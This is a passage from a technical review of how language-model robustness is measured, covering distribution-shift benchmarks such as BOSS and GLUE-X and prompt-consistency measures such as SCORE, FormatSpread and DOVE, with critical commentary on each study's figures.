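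None of these figures measures typing errors in ordinary messages to chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that people wrote less grammatically to AI assistants than to human agents, so rates from carefully written text may be too low for chatbot messages. *PromptSet* (2024) extrapolated from 200 hand-checked cases to estimate that about one in eight prompts written by programmers contains a typing error. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) instructs its simulated careless user to mistype roughly one word in five, an assumed rate well above the averages measured in the typing experiments.

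Even when typing errors occur at a realistic rate, a lower score doesn't always mean a less useful answer. In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), errors in the prompt often didn't make the translation worse, but they made models worse at following instructions about the output. This made the translation harder to extract automatically for scoring, though a person could still have found it.

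## Tests on data from a different source

A distributional test leaves its items unedited. The tester takes two datasets for the same task, such as film reviews and tweets that both need labelling as positive, neutral or negative, and compares a model's accuracy on them:

distribution gap = in-distribution accuracy − out-of-distribution accuracy

Unlike the accuracy drop, this gap reflects any differences in how hard the datasets are, how people labelled them and how often each answer occurs.

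### Changed inputs and changed answers

A new source can change the inputs without changing the right answers. An astronomy forum words its questions differently from a textbook, but Mercury is still the planet closest to the Sun. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs x changes but the relation between x and the answers y stays the same.

In concept shift, the relation between input and correct output changes. The gold answer to "How many known moons does Saturn have?" was 82 at the end of 2019, and astronomers have found many more since. A model that gives the current number is wrong according to a 2019 answer key. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) looks for this problem in factual benchmarks, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It defines an "evaluation misleading rate", the share of cases in which a model gives an up-to-date answer but is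 marked wrong because the gold answer is outdated.

A robust model should cope with covariate shift. If a model keeps giving its old answer under concept shift, either the model or the answer key is out of date, and the tester has to find out which.

### How BOSS chose its datasets

BOSS is the best-known distributional benchmark for language models. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* because earlier researchers had mostly chosen test sets for their popularity. For each of five tasks, researchers train a model on one large dataset and test it on three others.

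| Task | Reference dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | DynaSent (adversarial sentences), SemEval (tweets), SST (film reviews) |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (online comments) | AdvCivil (altered comments), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (written by GPT-3) |
| Natural language inference | MNLI | ANLI (adversarial), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (written by GPT-3) |
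| Finding names in text | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters news), E-NER (legal text), WNUT (social media) |
| Finding answers in a passage | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdversarialQA, NewsQA (CNN articles), SearchQA (quiz questions with search results) |

AdvCivil and AdversarialQA are adversarial tests whose data doesn't really come from a different source. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments, and AdversarialQA contains new questions about SQuAD passages.

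Yuan and colleagues selected the datasets in two main steps. They first used a model called SimCSE to convert every text into an embedding, averaged the embeddings for each dataset, and measured how similar the averages were. They then trained T5-large, a fairly small language model, on the reference dataset and tested it on all the candidates. They took at most one dataset per type of source and preferred those on which T5-large did worst. The table shows how this worked for sentiment.

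| Candidate | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of T5-large trained on Amazon | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 90.9 | Reference |
| DSC (product reviews) | 86.0 | 95.6 | No |
| DynaSent | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |
| Yelp | 49.2 | 89.3 | No |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 36.7 | 92.7 | No |
| SST (film reviews) | 33.7 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval | 24.7 | 49.9 | Yes |

The drop in accuracy influenced the choice of datasets more than similarity did. DynaSent was chosen over Yelp and IMDb even though it is more similar to Amazon. The two film-review datasets, SST and IMDb, differ from Amazon about equally, but T5-large's accuracy was 16 points lower on SST than on Amazon and 2 points higher on IMDb. One likely reason is that IMDb has no neutral reviews, and neutral is the label most easily confused with the other two.

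The meaning of "neutral" also changes between datasets. In the Amazon data, it means the reviewer gave three stars, while in SST it means a sentence's sentiment score fell in the middle fifth of a scale from 0 to 1. A model that learned the Amazon definition could understand a film review and still be marked wrong, so some of the gap on BOSS is concept shift.

### Small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones

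Yuan and colleagues compared small models fine-tuned on each reference dataset with larger models that received only a prompt. The table compares the small models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model whose prompt included a few worked examples from the reference dataset. The figures are accuracies, except for the last two tasks, which use F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly included text.

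| Task | Fine-tuned: reference | Fine-tuned: mean of other three | Davinci: reference | Davinci: mean of other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Names | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Answers in a passage | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |
| Average | 88.4 | 53.5 | 73.0 | 60.9 |

The small models won on all five reference datasets, while Davinci won on 9 of the 15 others. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better for familiar data and prompting a large model is better for unfamiliar data.

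The second half of that advice is weaker than it looks, because the small model's sentiment scores match, to two decimal places, those of the T5-large used to choose the datasets. The benchmark therefore includes datasets chosen because this model failed on them, but none chosen because Davinci did. On a neutral selection that included IMDb and Yelp, the small model would have done much better.

A small gap isn't always a good sign either. Davinci's gap for finding names is 0.1 points, but it did worse than the small model on all four datasets.

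The prompted models also give a rough idea of how much harder the other datasets are. GPT-3.5-turbo, given instructions but no examples, averaged 69.7 on the reference datasets and 56.7 on the rest. Yuan and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned it on any of them, so this 13-point gap can't come from specialising in the reference data. If the gap reflects difficulty, then difficulty accounts for more than a third of the small models' 35-point gap. GPT-3.5-turbo may have seen some of the datasets during its original training, so this estimate is uncertain.

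Interpreting a score also requires knowing how often each answer is correct. On ContractNLI, T0-3B and T5-3B, given no examples, both scored exactly 46.29%. The most plausible explanation is that both gave the same single answer to every item. If so, the fine-tuned small model, at 37.1%, scored lower than it would have by always giving that answer.

### How the two accuracies move together

Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, training length, the number of training examples and the number of adjustable parameters. This gave them many models with different reference accuracies. They plotted each model's accuracy on the other datasets against its reference accuracy and found three patterns.

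The most common pattern was **a straight line**, which appeared for sentiment, names and most of the toxicity data. Its slope was less than one. If a model gains ten points on the reference dataset but only six on data from another source, the gap grows by four points even though the model improved on both. Ranking models by their raw gap would therefore penalise the better model.

In the passage-reading task, accuracy on datasets from other sources rose slowly at first and then quickly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on the reference dataset, before learning the task itself.

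In natural language inference, accuracy on data from a different source followed a **V shape**, first falling and then recovering as models got stronger. The proposed explanation is that mid-range models rely on a misleading cue, such as how many words the two texts share, which stronger models learn to ignore. In the published example, from MNLI to ANLI, accuracy on ANLI stays between about 28% and 38%. Random guessing among three labels gives about 33%, so these models had barely learned to do ANLI, and the turning point may not mean much.

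One pair of datasets, Civil Comments and AdvCivil, fitted none of these patterns. Accuracy on AdvCivil fell steadily as accuracy on Civil Comments rose, which would be expected if the extra accuracy came from cues that the typos and distracting sentences destroy.

Five training methods meant to improve robustness did little to close the gaps. Only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets, and ordinary fine-tuning remained hard to beat.

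### GLUE-X and the human baseline

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used the same protocol with a different selection of datasets. It trained models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 other datasets with the same labels. The score of the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, a drop of 16.3%. The average drop across models was about 20%.

GLUE-X also tested people, which is its most useful feature. Annotators read instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 items from each unfamiliar dataset. Their average score fell 7 points, from 87.1 to 80.1, while ELECTRA's fell 14.6. A large part of the model's loss therefore probably comes from harder items or different labelling conventions, which affect people too.

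People still beat ELECTRA by 5.5 points on the unfamiliar data, but nearly half of that lead comes from one of the eight tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where people scored 59.0 and ELECTRA 37.9. ELECTRA beat people on sentiment, 94.7 to 92.4.

That sentiment result seems to conflict with BOSS, where the fine-tuned model averaged 57.5 on unfamiliar sentiment data. The results differ mostly because the benchmarks use different test data and labels. GLUE-X trains on film reviews and tests on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian online shop, with only two labels. BOSS excludes IMDb and Yelp as too easy and uses three labels. Whether models seem robust to new sources of sentiment data depends almost entirely on which selection the reader thinks is closer to real use.

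### Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

Training a second model on a dataset is a direct way to find out whether the dataset is simply harder. If that model also does badly, unfamiliarity can't be the main problem.

WANLI, one of BOSS's inference datasets, allows this comparison. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) started with MNLI items on which a model's confidence had varied most during training. For each one, they found four similar items and had GPT-3 write new items with the same pattern of reasoning. In one MNLI item, for example, a 5% chance that a part is free of defects implies a 95% chance of a defect. In GPT-3's version, 1% of the seats were vacant, so 99% were occupied. An automatic filter kept the half of the new items estimated to be most ambiguous for the model, and two people labelled each of those.

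RoBERTa-large scored 64.6% on WANLI after training on MNLI and 75.4% after training on WANLI itself. That 11-point gain still left a quarter of the answers wrong. In BOSS, T5-large scored 26 points lower on WANLI than on MNLI, so more than half of that gap is probably not due to the unfamiliar data source. Results on ANLI were similar, with RoBERTa-large scoring 32.4% after training on MNLI and only 55.2% after training on ANLI.

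Some of WANLI's remaining errors come from items where more than one label is defensible. The two annotators often disagreed, and when they did, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random. In one such item, the first text says that violent crime has dropped by "almost half" and the second says that it has not dropped by half. No model could reliably get full marks on a test with items like this.

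### Comparison with the trend across models

Training a second model is expensive, and impossible when the developer doesn't allow it. The alternative is to compare the model with others. If many models score about 20 points lower on a second dataset than on the first, another model with a similar drop is not unusually fragile.

The tester plots many models' accuracies on both datasets, fits a line, and calculates how far each model lies above or below it:

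effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − accuracy that the trend predicts from in-distribution accuracy

Suppose the trend predicts that a model scoring 80% on textbook questions about planets will score 60% on forum questions, and that a model scoring 90% will score 66%. Model A scores 80% and 60%, and Model B scores 90% and 70%. Both have a gap of 20 points, but Model A's effective robustness is zero and Model B's is 4 points. If the forum questions were harder for every model, the trend line would be lower and the comparison between the two models would barely change.

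*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) applied this measure to image classifiers. Among the more accurate classifiers, the main ones above the line were trained on far more data than usual, though extra data didn't always help. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues found that models above the line are extremely rare. Models pre-trained on large datasets rose above it partway through fine-tuning but fell back to it by the end.

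The same holds for many language tests. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated over 350 models on 16 datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. In many cases, accuracy on the familiar data alone determined accuracy on the unfamiliar data. Models that received only a prompt were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, which agrees with the BOSS results.

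Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that when models have different training data, a single reference dataset may be in-distribution for one model and not for another. A model that never trained on the reference data will score lower on it, so the trend predicts a lower score on other data, and the model appears robust. When they controlled for accuracy on several reference sets, covering the training data of all the models, the apparent advantage of some well-known image models shrank. The comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models has the same weakness, because only the fine-tuned models were trained specifically on the reference data.

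The correction also applies to one pair of datasets at a time. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that exceeds its predicted accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset also does so on others. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on MNLI or another inference dataset, SNLI, and tested checkpoints from each training run on seven other datasets. For each checkpoint, they calculated how far the accuracy on each of the seven was above or below the level predicted from the model's in-distribution score, and then correlated these differences between datasets.

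Boglioni and colleagues found no overall pattern. Results on two test sets could agree strongly for one model and disagree for another, and larger models were no more consistent. They conclude, surely rightly, that a single unfamiliar dataset isn't enough to judge a model. For example, OPT-30B, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

The missing correlations are less informative than that example. OPT scored within a few points of chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS at every size. If a model is guessing, changes in its score are mostly noise, which won't correlate with anything.

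### Undisclosed training data

These tests assume that the tester knows what data a model was trained on. That was reasonable for a T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, at least for the fine-tuning stage. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot with undisclosed training data, which may have included the supposedly unfamiliar test set and its gold answers.

Yuan and colleagues say it is unclear which of their datasets are out-of-distribution for large language models, and that the only confirmed shift is temporal. Yang and colleagues raise the same problem for GLUE-X. Open training data doesn't fully solve it. Boglioni and colleagues couldn't establish whether OLMo2's public training data included their test sets, because searching so much text was too difficult.

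Some researchers simply assume that their test data is out-of-distribution for the model. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, treat Flipkart reviews and DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, as out-of-distribution for Llama 2 and Mixtral. The medical data is at least specialised, but product reviews are common on the web, so Flipkart's probably resemble text the models were trained on.

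Tests on specialist subjects and dialects partly answer the objection. Contracts, medical cases and regional speech are probably rarer in training data than news or film reviews, but a tester who can't inspect the data can't say how much rarer. This material is also often harder for people who aren't specialists or don't speak the dialect, so the problem of difficulty applies here too.

### Unfamiliar styles and recent events in DecodingTrust

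DecodingTrust restyles film reviews, although a distributional test is supposed to leave its items unchanged. The advantage is that each restyled review can be compared with its original. Wang and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to rewrite the 872 reviews in SST-2's development set in each style, once conservatively and once more strongly. The table shows accuracy on the more strongly restyled reviews.

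| Style | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7 | 94.4 |
| Tweet | 81.0 | 90.6 |
| Romantic poetry | 69.3 | 85.8 |
| Shakespeare | 64.6 | 83.1 |
| Bible | 63.1 | 83.1 |

The tweets are a useful control because both models must have seen enormous numbers of them. The loss on tweets, 4 points for GPT-4 and 8 for GPT-3.5, therefore probably comes from the paraphrasing damaging the reviews. The further losses could come from the unfamiliar style or from worse damage, since a more strongly Shakespearean paraphrase keeps less of the reviewer's opinion. GPT-3.5 scored 80.1% on the conservative Shakespeare version, 15 points more than on the stronger one.

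Deniz and colleagues reuse this test as an out-of-distribution measure in aiXamine, with 9,592 sentences. That is 872 times 11, and DecodingTrust lists 11 versions of each review, counting the original, so the score probably includes the unaltered reviews. The rewritten reviews have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them.

DecodingTrust tested models on recent events with 855 multiple-choice news questions from 2020 and 263 from early 2023. GPT-4 declined to answer most of the 2023 questions, so Wang and colleagues also report accuracy on only the questions each model answered. Between the 2020 and 2023 questions, this accuracy fell from 90.8% to 73.6% for GPT-4 and from 87.3% to 69.2% for GPT-3.5.

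When "I don't know" was added as an option, GPT-4 answered only 29 of the 263 questions from 2023 but got 25 right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 86.2%. The option lowered GPT-4's overall accuracy on the older questions too, from 77.4% to 60.8%. GPT-3.5 didn't become more reliable on the questions it answered.

Questions about recent news test whether a model signals uncertainty when its training data doesn't contain the answer. A model can't work out last week's news from the question, so a wrong answer is a different kind of failure from misreading a review in an unfamiliar style.

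### Dated items

Dates are the strongest evidence that an item is new, since a model can't have trained on text written after its training data was collected. Testers can also generate new items, such as mathematics problems with new numbers. In either case, they have to show that the new items are no harder than the old ones.

*InteractBench* (2026), a set of competitive programming problems, uses release years to look for memorised answers. It plots each model's average score on all problems released from a given year onwards, for successive starting years. If a model had memorised the older problems, its score should fall suddenly once they are excluded. The curves for six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, changed only gradually. This is mildly reassuring, but each point averages all the later problems, which would smooth out a sudden fall, and the check can't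 detect memorised problems spread evenly over the years.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, deal with difficulty more convincingly. They trained separate models, each with 411 million parameters, on web text from a single year, using three collections that begin in 2013. They then tested every model on every year and calculated

excess loss = loss of the model trained on year s, tested on year t − loss of the model trained and tested on year t

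If text from 2020 is harder to predict than text from 2015, it is harder for both models, so the subtraction removes most of that difference. Excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew steadily with the gap between training and test years. It was also larger when a model trained on the past was tested on the future than the other way round. This matters in practice because every deployed model is used on text written after its training data.

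Some of this change comes from which websites were collected rather than how people write. Subject matter shifted most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, began to cover many more websites.

Thomas and colleagues also ran 19 open models on 12 datasets with dated items. Recent scores predicted future ones best. When only the latest year's accuracy was used to predict the next year's, the average error was about a third lower than when the average of all the earlier years was used, which is in effect what an undated benchmark measures.

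But accuracy doesn't always fall on newer data. Two GPT-5.6 models scored lower on newer items in SCIDOCA, which tests scientific citation prediction, but higher on newer items in StreamingQA, which asks about news. StreamingQA stops in 2020, years before GPT-5.6, so the models' training cutoff can't explain the improvement. The newer questions may be easier, or the web may cover newer events more fully. The excess-loss method can't determine the cause because there is no GPT-5.6 trained on a single year of data to compare with.

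### Controlled training data

The remaining option is for the tester to control the training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain essentially no typing errors. Any typo is then out-of-distribution, and because the model reads one character at a time, a typo can't also change how it splits the word into tokens. The drawback is that a model trained on children's stories isn't much like a chatbot.

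In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) controlled only the last stage of training, which let them use more realistic models. Their framework, LENS, draws on WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models, and sorts the English ones by date, type of user and location. LENS has 192 combinations of training and test data, such as requests from Tokyo for training and requests from California for testing.

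For each combination, they fine-tuned one model on a different group from the test requests and another, the oracle, on the same group. Both started from the same base model, so their training before fine-tuning was identical. GPT-4o then judged which of the two gave the better reply. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning 81 models in all.

The model with the wrong training data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the groups were types of user. These rates measure how often it did worse, not by how much, so they don't by themselves establish the large drop in performance that Seegmiller and Preum describe. Two equally good models would each lose about 50% if there were no ties, and an oracle that was only slightly better every time would win 100%. The figures do show that matching data reliably helps, though some of the benefit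 may come from near-identical requests. The oracle never trained on the test requests, but heavy chatbot users may send nearly the same request many times.

LENS also measures how different the groups are, which Seegmiller and Preum say earlier testers assumed without checking. They used MAUVE, which measures the overlap between two collections of text and gives lower scores to larger differences. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later requests and 0.05 between locations. At least for these users, requests differed much more between locations than over time.

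## Consistency across prompts, answer orders and random seeds

Consistency tests compare a model's answers with each other, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer can still get a perfect score. Accuracy can stay the same even when the answers change. A model that scores 70% under each of two prompts may have got the same questions right both times, or it may have got 20 questions right only under the first prompt and another 20 right only under the second.

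### How SCORE varies the test

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, used three existing datasets: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question; AGIEval, which draws on exams such as the SAT and LSAT; and MATH, a set of competition problems without options. They tested each model in three ways:

- They gave it ten ordinary prompts, none chosen to cause failures. The prompts differ in wording, in where the question appears and in whether they ask for step-by-step reasoning.
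- They ran one fixed prompt with five random seeds at temperature 0.7.
- They kept that prompt and reordered the options, putting the correct answer at A for every question in one run, at B for every question in the next, and so on. MMLU-Pro had ten such runs and AGIEval four.

Placing all the correct answers at one letter also shows whether a model prefers that letter. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks A for the rest. It scores 100% when every correct answer is at A, and 60% when every correct answer is at B, C or D. If the testers shuffled the options at random instead, about a quarter of the correct answers would be at A. The model would then score about 70% in every run, and its accuracy would not reveal the preference.

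The range of scores overstates the effect of an ordinary reshuffle. On AGIEval, Mistral Nemo 12B's accuracy ranged from 35.9% to 65.1% depending on the position of the correct answers, but few real exams would produce either score. The most likely explanation for the gap is a strong preference for certain letters.

### Calculating the consistency rate

For each question, the tester counts the pairs of answers that agree and divides by the number of possible pairs. The consistency rate is the average over all questions:

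consistency rate = mean over questions of (agreeing pairs ÷ all pairs)

Ten answers form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. If a model answers A seven times and B three times, the seven A's form 21 agreeing pairs and the three B's form 3. The pairwise agreement rate is therefore 24 of 45, or 53%, even though 70% of the answers are the same. The rate is the same whether the correct answer is A, B or neither.

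These pairs are unordered, so A-then-B and B-then-A count as one pair. The paper's formula sums over every i and j that differ, which, if read literally, would count each pair twice and allow rates of up to 200%.

For MATH, software checks whether two answers are mathematically equivalent, so 1/2 agrees with 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the paper describes comparing letters, but the reordering results must have been calculated by comparing the options those letters stood for. A model that correctly picks Mercury every time has to give a different letter in each run. Llama-3.1 405B averaged 73.1% accuracy and 83.1% consistency under reordering, which would be impossible if only the letters were compared.

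Consistency depends partly on accuracy, since two correct answers to a question always agree. A model that is always right on 70% of the questions has a consistency rate of at least 70%, however erratic it is on the rest. The rate is therefore most informative when two models differ in accuracy but not in consistency. Under reordering, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B had nearly equal rates on MMLU-Pro (76.1% and 76.6%), but Llama-3 was about 9.5 points less accurate, so it must have repeated its wrong answers more often.

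### Results on MMLU-Pro

All nine models in the study came out between April and July 2024. For six of them, the table shows the lowest accuracy, highest accuracy and consistency rate (CR), all as percentages.

| Model | Ten prompts | CR | Ten answer orders | CR | Five seeds | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 69.5–73.9 | 79.8 | 70.5–75.3 | 83.1 | 72.6–72.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54.8–68.3 | 72.0 | 63.7–69.9 | 76.6 | 65.6–67.1 | 74.8 |
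| Mistral Large 123B | 49.9–68.5 | 70.2 | 65.0–69.1 | 79.1 | 65.3–66.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 49.1–62.7 | 70.8 | 52.2–62.0 | 76.1 | 57.2–57.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33.3–48.6 | 47.9 | 41.1–51.6 | 59.6 | 44.1–46.2 | 54.4 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 34.6–44.8 | 49.1 | 38.5–52.2 | 65.9 | 44.4–44.9 | 92.5 |

One prompt produced unusually low scores for every model. Nalbandyan and colleagues say they excluded it from further analysis to avoid exaggeration, but the published prompt ranges still seem to include it for most models. For example, Mistral Large's lowest score is 49.9% in those ranges but 59.2% in a combined table that excludes the prompt. Without that prompt, Mistral Large's range shrinks from 18.6 points to 9.3.

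The researchers call the outlier a "curious phenomenon", but the prompt's wording suggests two possible causes. It tells the model to reply with only a single letter, then to conclude with a sentence that begins "The best answer is". A model that follows the first instruction can't reason in writing before it answers, which would lower its accuracy on hard questions. It may also omit the sentence from which the scorer extracts the letter.

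Reordering had a large effect on the comparison between Llama-3.1 405B and Llama-3.1 70B. The 405B model led by less than a point when its score on its worst order was compared with the 70B model's score on its best, and by almost 12 points when its best was compared with the 70B model's worst. Two laboratories that each tested one model with a different order could report either result. A single tester who used the same order for both models might never see a gap that small or that large. The difference between the models' mean scores is 6.1 points.

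Changing the seed had little effect on average scores but changed many individual answers. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy varied by about two points, yet the model gave the same answer under all five seeds to 37.9% of the questions. Llama-3.1 405B did so for 73.4%. On MATH, 85% of answers to the easiest problems were identical across seeds, compared with 29.6% for the hardest.

Qwen-2 7B had the highest consistency across seeds, 92.5%, but a mean accuracy of only 44.6%, so it was repeating most of its mistakes. It was much less consistent across prompts, at 49.1%. Its consistency across seeds may have been high because it answered the fixed prompt briefly, which left fewer random choices that could change the outcome. On MATH, where a model has to write out a solution, its consistency across seeds fell to 68.3%.

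Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that, of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats the same errors is preferable. This is true for a user who wants predictable behaviour, but repeated errors are worse for a user who asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer, because asking again will not correct them.

### Searching for the best and worst format

The ten prompts in SCORE are a small, fixed sample. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, which estimates how far accuracy can vary across a much larger set of formats. It keeps the wording and changes only the layout, such as capital letters, spacing, the mark after a heading like "Passage", and whether the options have letters or Roman numerals. The result is a spread:

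performance spread = highest accuracy across formats − lowest accuracy across formats

Running every format on every item would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among many candidates. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's true accuracy. In each round, it draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. It uses half of the trials to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst, testing the format with the lowest draw instead.

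Sclar and colleagues tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and found a median spread of 7.5 points. The largest spread they report was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Which model scored higher also depended on the format. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

Spreads from different studies are hard to compare because adding formats can only widen the range. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats. The older open models were tested on ten formats and might have had much larger spreads across 320.

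### Average, best and worst wording

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instruction. They had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 paraphrases for each of 25 tasks, removed the faulty ones by hand, and tested up to 16 models on the rest. For 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two valid paraphrases that produced mostly opposite model rankings. Small edits could help one model and harm another. For example, changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised the average accuracy of Flan-T5-XL by 46 points and lowered that of Flan-T5-large by 28.

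They recommend different scores for different users. A company that builds one fixed instruction into its product can look for the best wording, so it needs the maximum accuracy. The average is more useful to a model's developer, who can't control how people will phrase their requests. A combined score rewards models that do well on both:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, so its combined score was 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. The maximum is probably too high, because Mizrahi and colleagues tested each paraphrase on only 100 items, and the highest of some 200 noisy estimates will usually be above that paraphrase's true accuracy. They advise developers to confirm the highest-scoring instruction on new items.

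In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how models performed on the worst wording of each user request. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and a GPT-4 model judged whether each reply beat a reference reply. Averaged over requests, Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 9.4% on the worst wording, 54.9% on the best and 29.2% overall. Different models rarely had the same worst wording, so a tester can't draw up one list of bad prompts to avoid.

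Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request. The lowest of eleven noisy scores is likely to be well below their average, so some of the 45-point gap would appear even if wording had no effect. The judge can also add noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed GPT-4o-mini's preference between two replies on two of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on three.

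### Measures based on pairs of prompts

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of answers, as SCORE does, but by whether each is correct. Its PromptSensiScore is the average difference in correctness between two prompts for the same question. In the example with seven A's and three B's, if A is correct, 21 of the 45 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so the score is 0.47. If C is correct, all ten answers are wrong and the score is 0, the best possible. The consistency rate is 53% in both cases, so only the consistency rate shows that the model is switching between wrong answers in the second case.

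Zhuo and colleagues tested models with twelve prompts per dataset and found that sensitivity to the prompt depended on the task as well as the model. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was robust on a test of common sense but the most sensitive of the eight models on MATH. Models also tended to be more robust when they assigned a higher probability to the correct answer.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, don't use the gold answer at all. Their index takes the model's reply to one prompt and measures how much its probability changes when another prompt with the same intent replaces the original. For N prompts x and their replies y, it is

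(1 / N(N − 1)) Σ (1 / Lⱼ) |log (P(yⱼ | xᵢ) ÷ P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of prompts and Lⱼ is the length of reply yⱼ in tokens. If a one-token reply has a probability of 0.8 under its own prompt and 0.4 under the other, the pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The index can therefore detect a loss of confidence even when the reply stays the same. Its disadvantage is that the tester needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

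On multiple-choice questions, changing the template had by far the largest effect for all eight models. Llama-2-7b had an index of 1.12 for templates, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. An index of 1.12 corresponds to roughly a threefold change in probability per token. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect for six of the eight models. A study that tests only one kind of variation or one kind of task could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which changes matter.

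### Varying everything at once

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) combines five kinds of prompt change: 13 phrasings, 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators, 6 answer orders, and the inclusion or omission of worked examples. This gives 6,552 versions of each question. The dataset contains more than 250 million outputs, all from open models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose how a text continues, ranged from 1% to 99%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so failing to understand the questions can't by itself explain a score of 1%. One of the answer orders always puts the correct option first, so a strong preference for a position could explain much of this range, as with SCORE's placement of correct answers.

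Habba and colleagues also found some questions that a model got wrong in every version. Those failures are better evidence of missing knowledge or ability than a wrong answer to a single prompt. Worked examples made scores more stable, but the scores still varied widely. Zhuo and colleagues, and Chatterjee and colleagues, likewise found that even one example usually reduced sensitivity.

| Source | What changes | What the study reports | Uses gold answers? |
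|---|---|---|---|
| Nalbandyan and colleagues | Prompts, seeds and answer orders, one at a time | Accuracy range and consistency rate | For accuracy only |
| Sclar and colleagues | Layout | Highest minus lowest accuracy | Yes |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Wording of the instruction | Maximum, average and combined scores | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | Wording of each request | Worst, best and average win rates | No, a judge compares replies |
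| Zhuo and colleagues | Wording and style of prompts | Difference in correctness or quality | Where they exist |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Spelling, templates and wording | Change in a reply's probability | No |
| Habba and colleagues | Five features together | Distribution of accuracy | Yes |

None of these designs specifies how many prompts are enough. *RELIABLEEVAL*, by Lior, Habba and colleagues, proposes a method for estimating how many prompts a tester needs to sample for a meaningful result.

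### Is the model inconsistent, or the scorer?

A scorer that accepts only option letters can make a model look inconsistent, because it rejects correct answers written out in words. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from this kind of scoring error.

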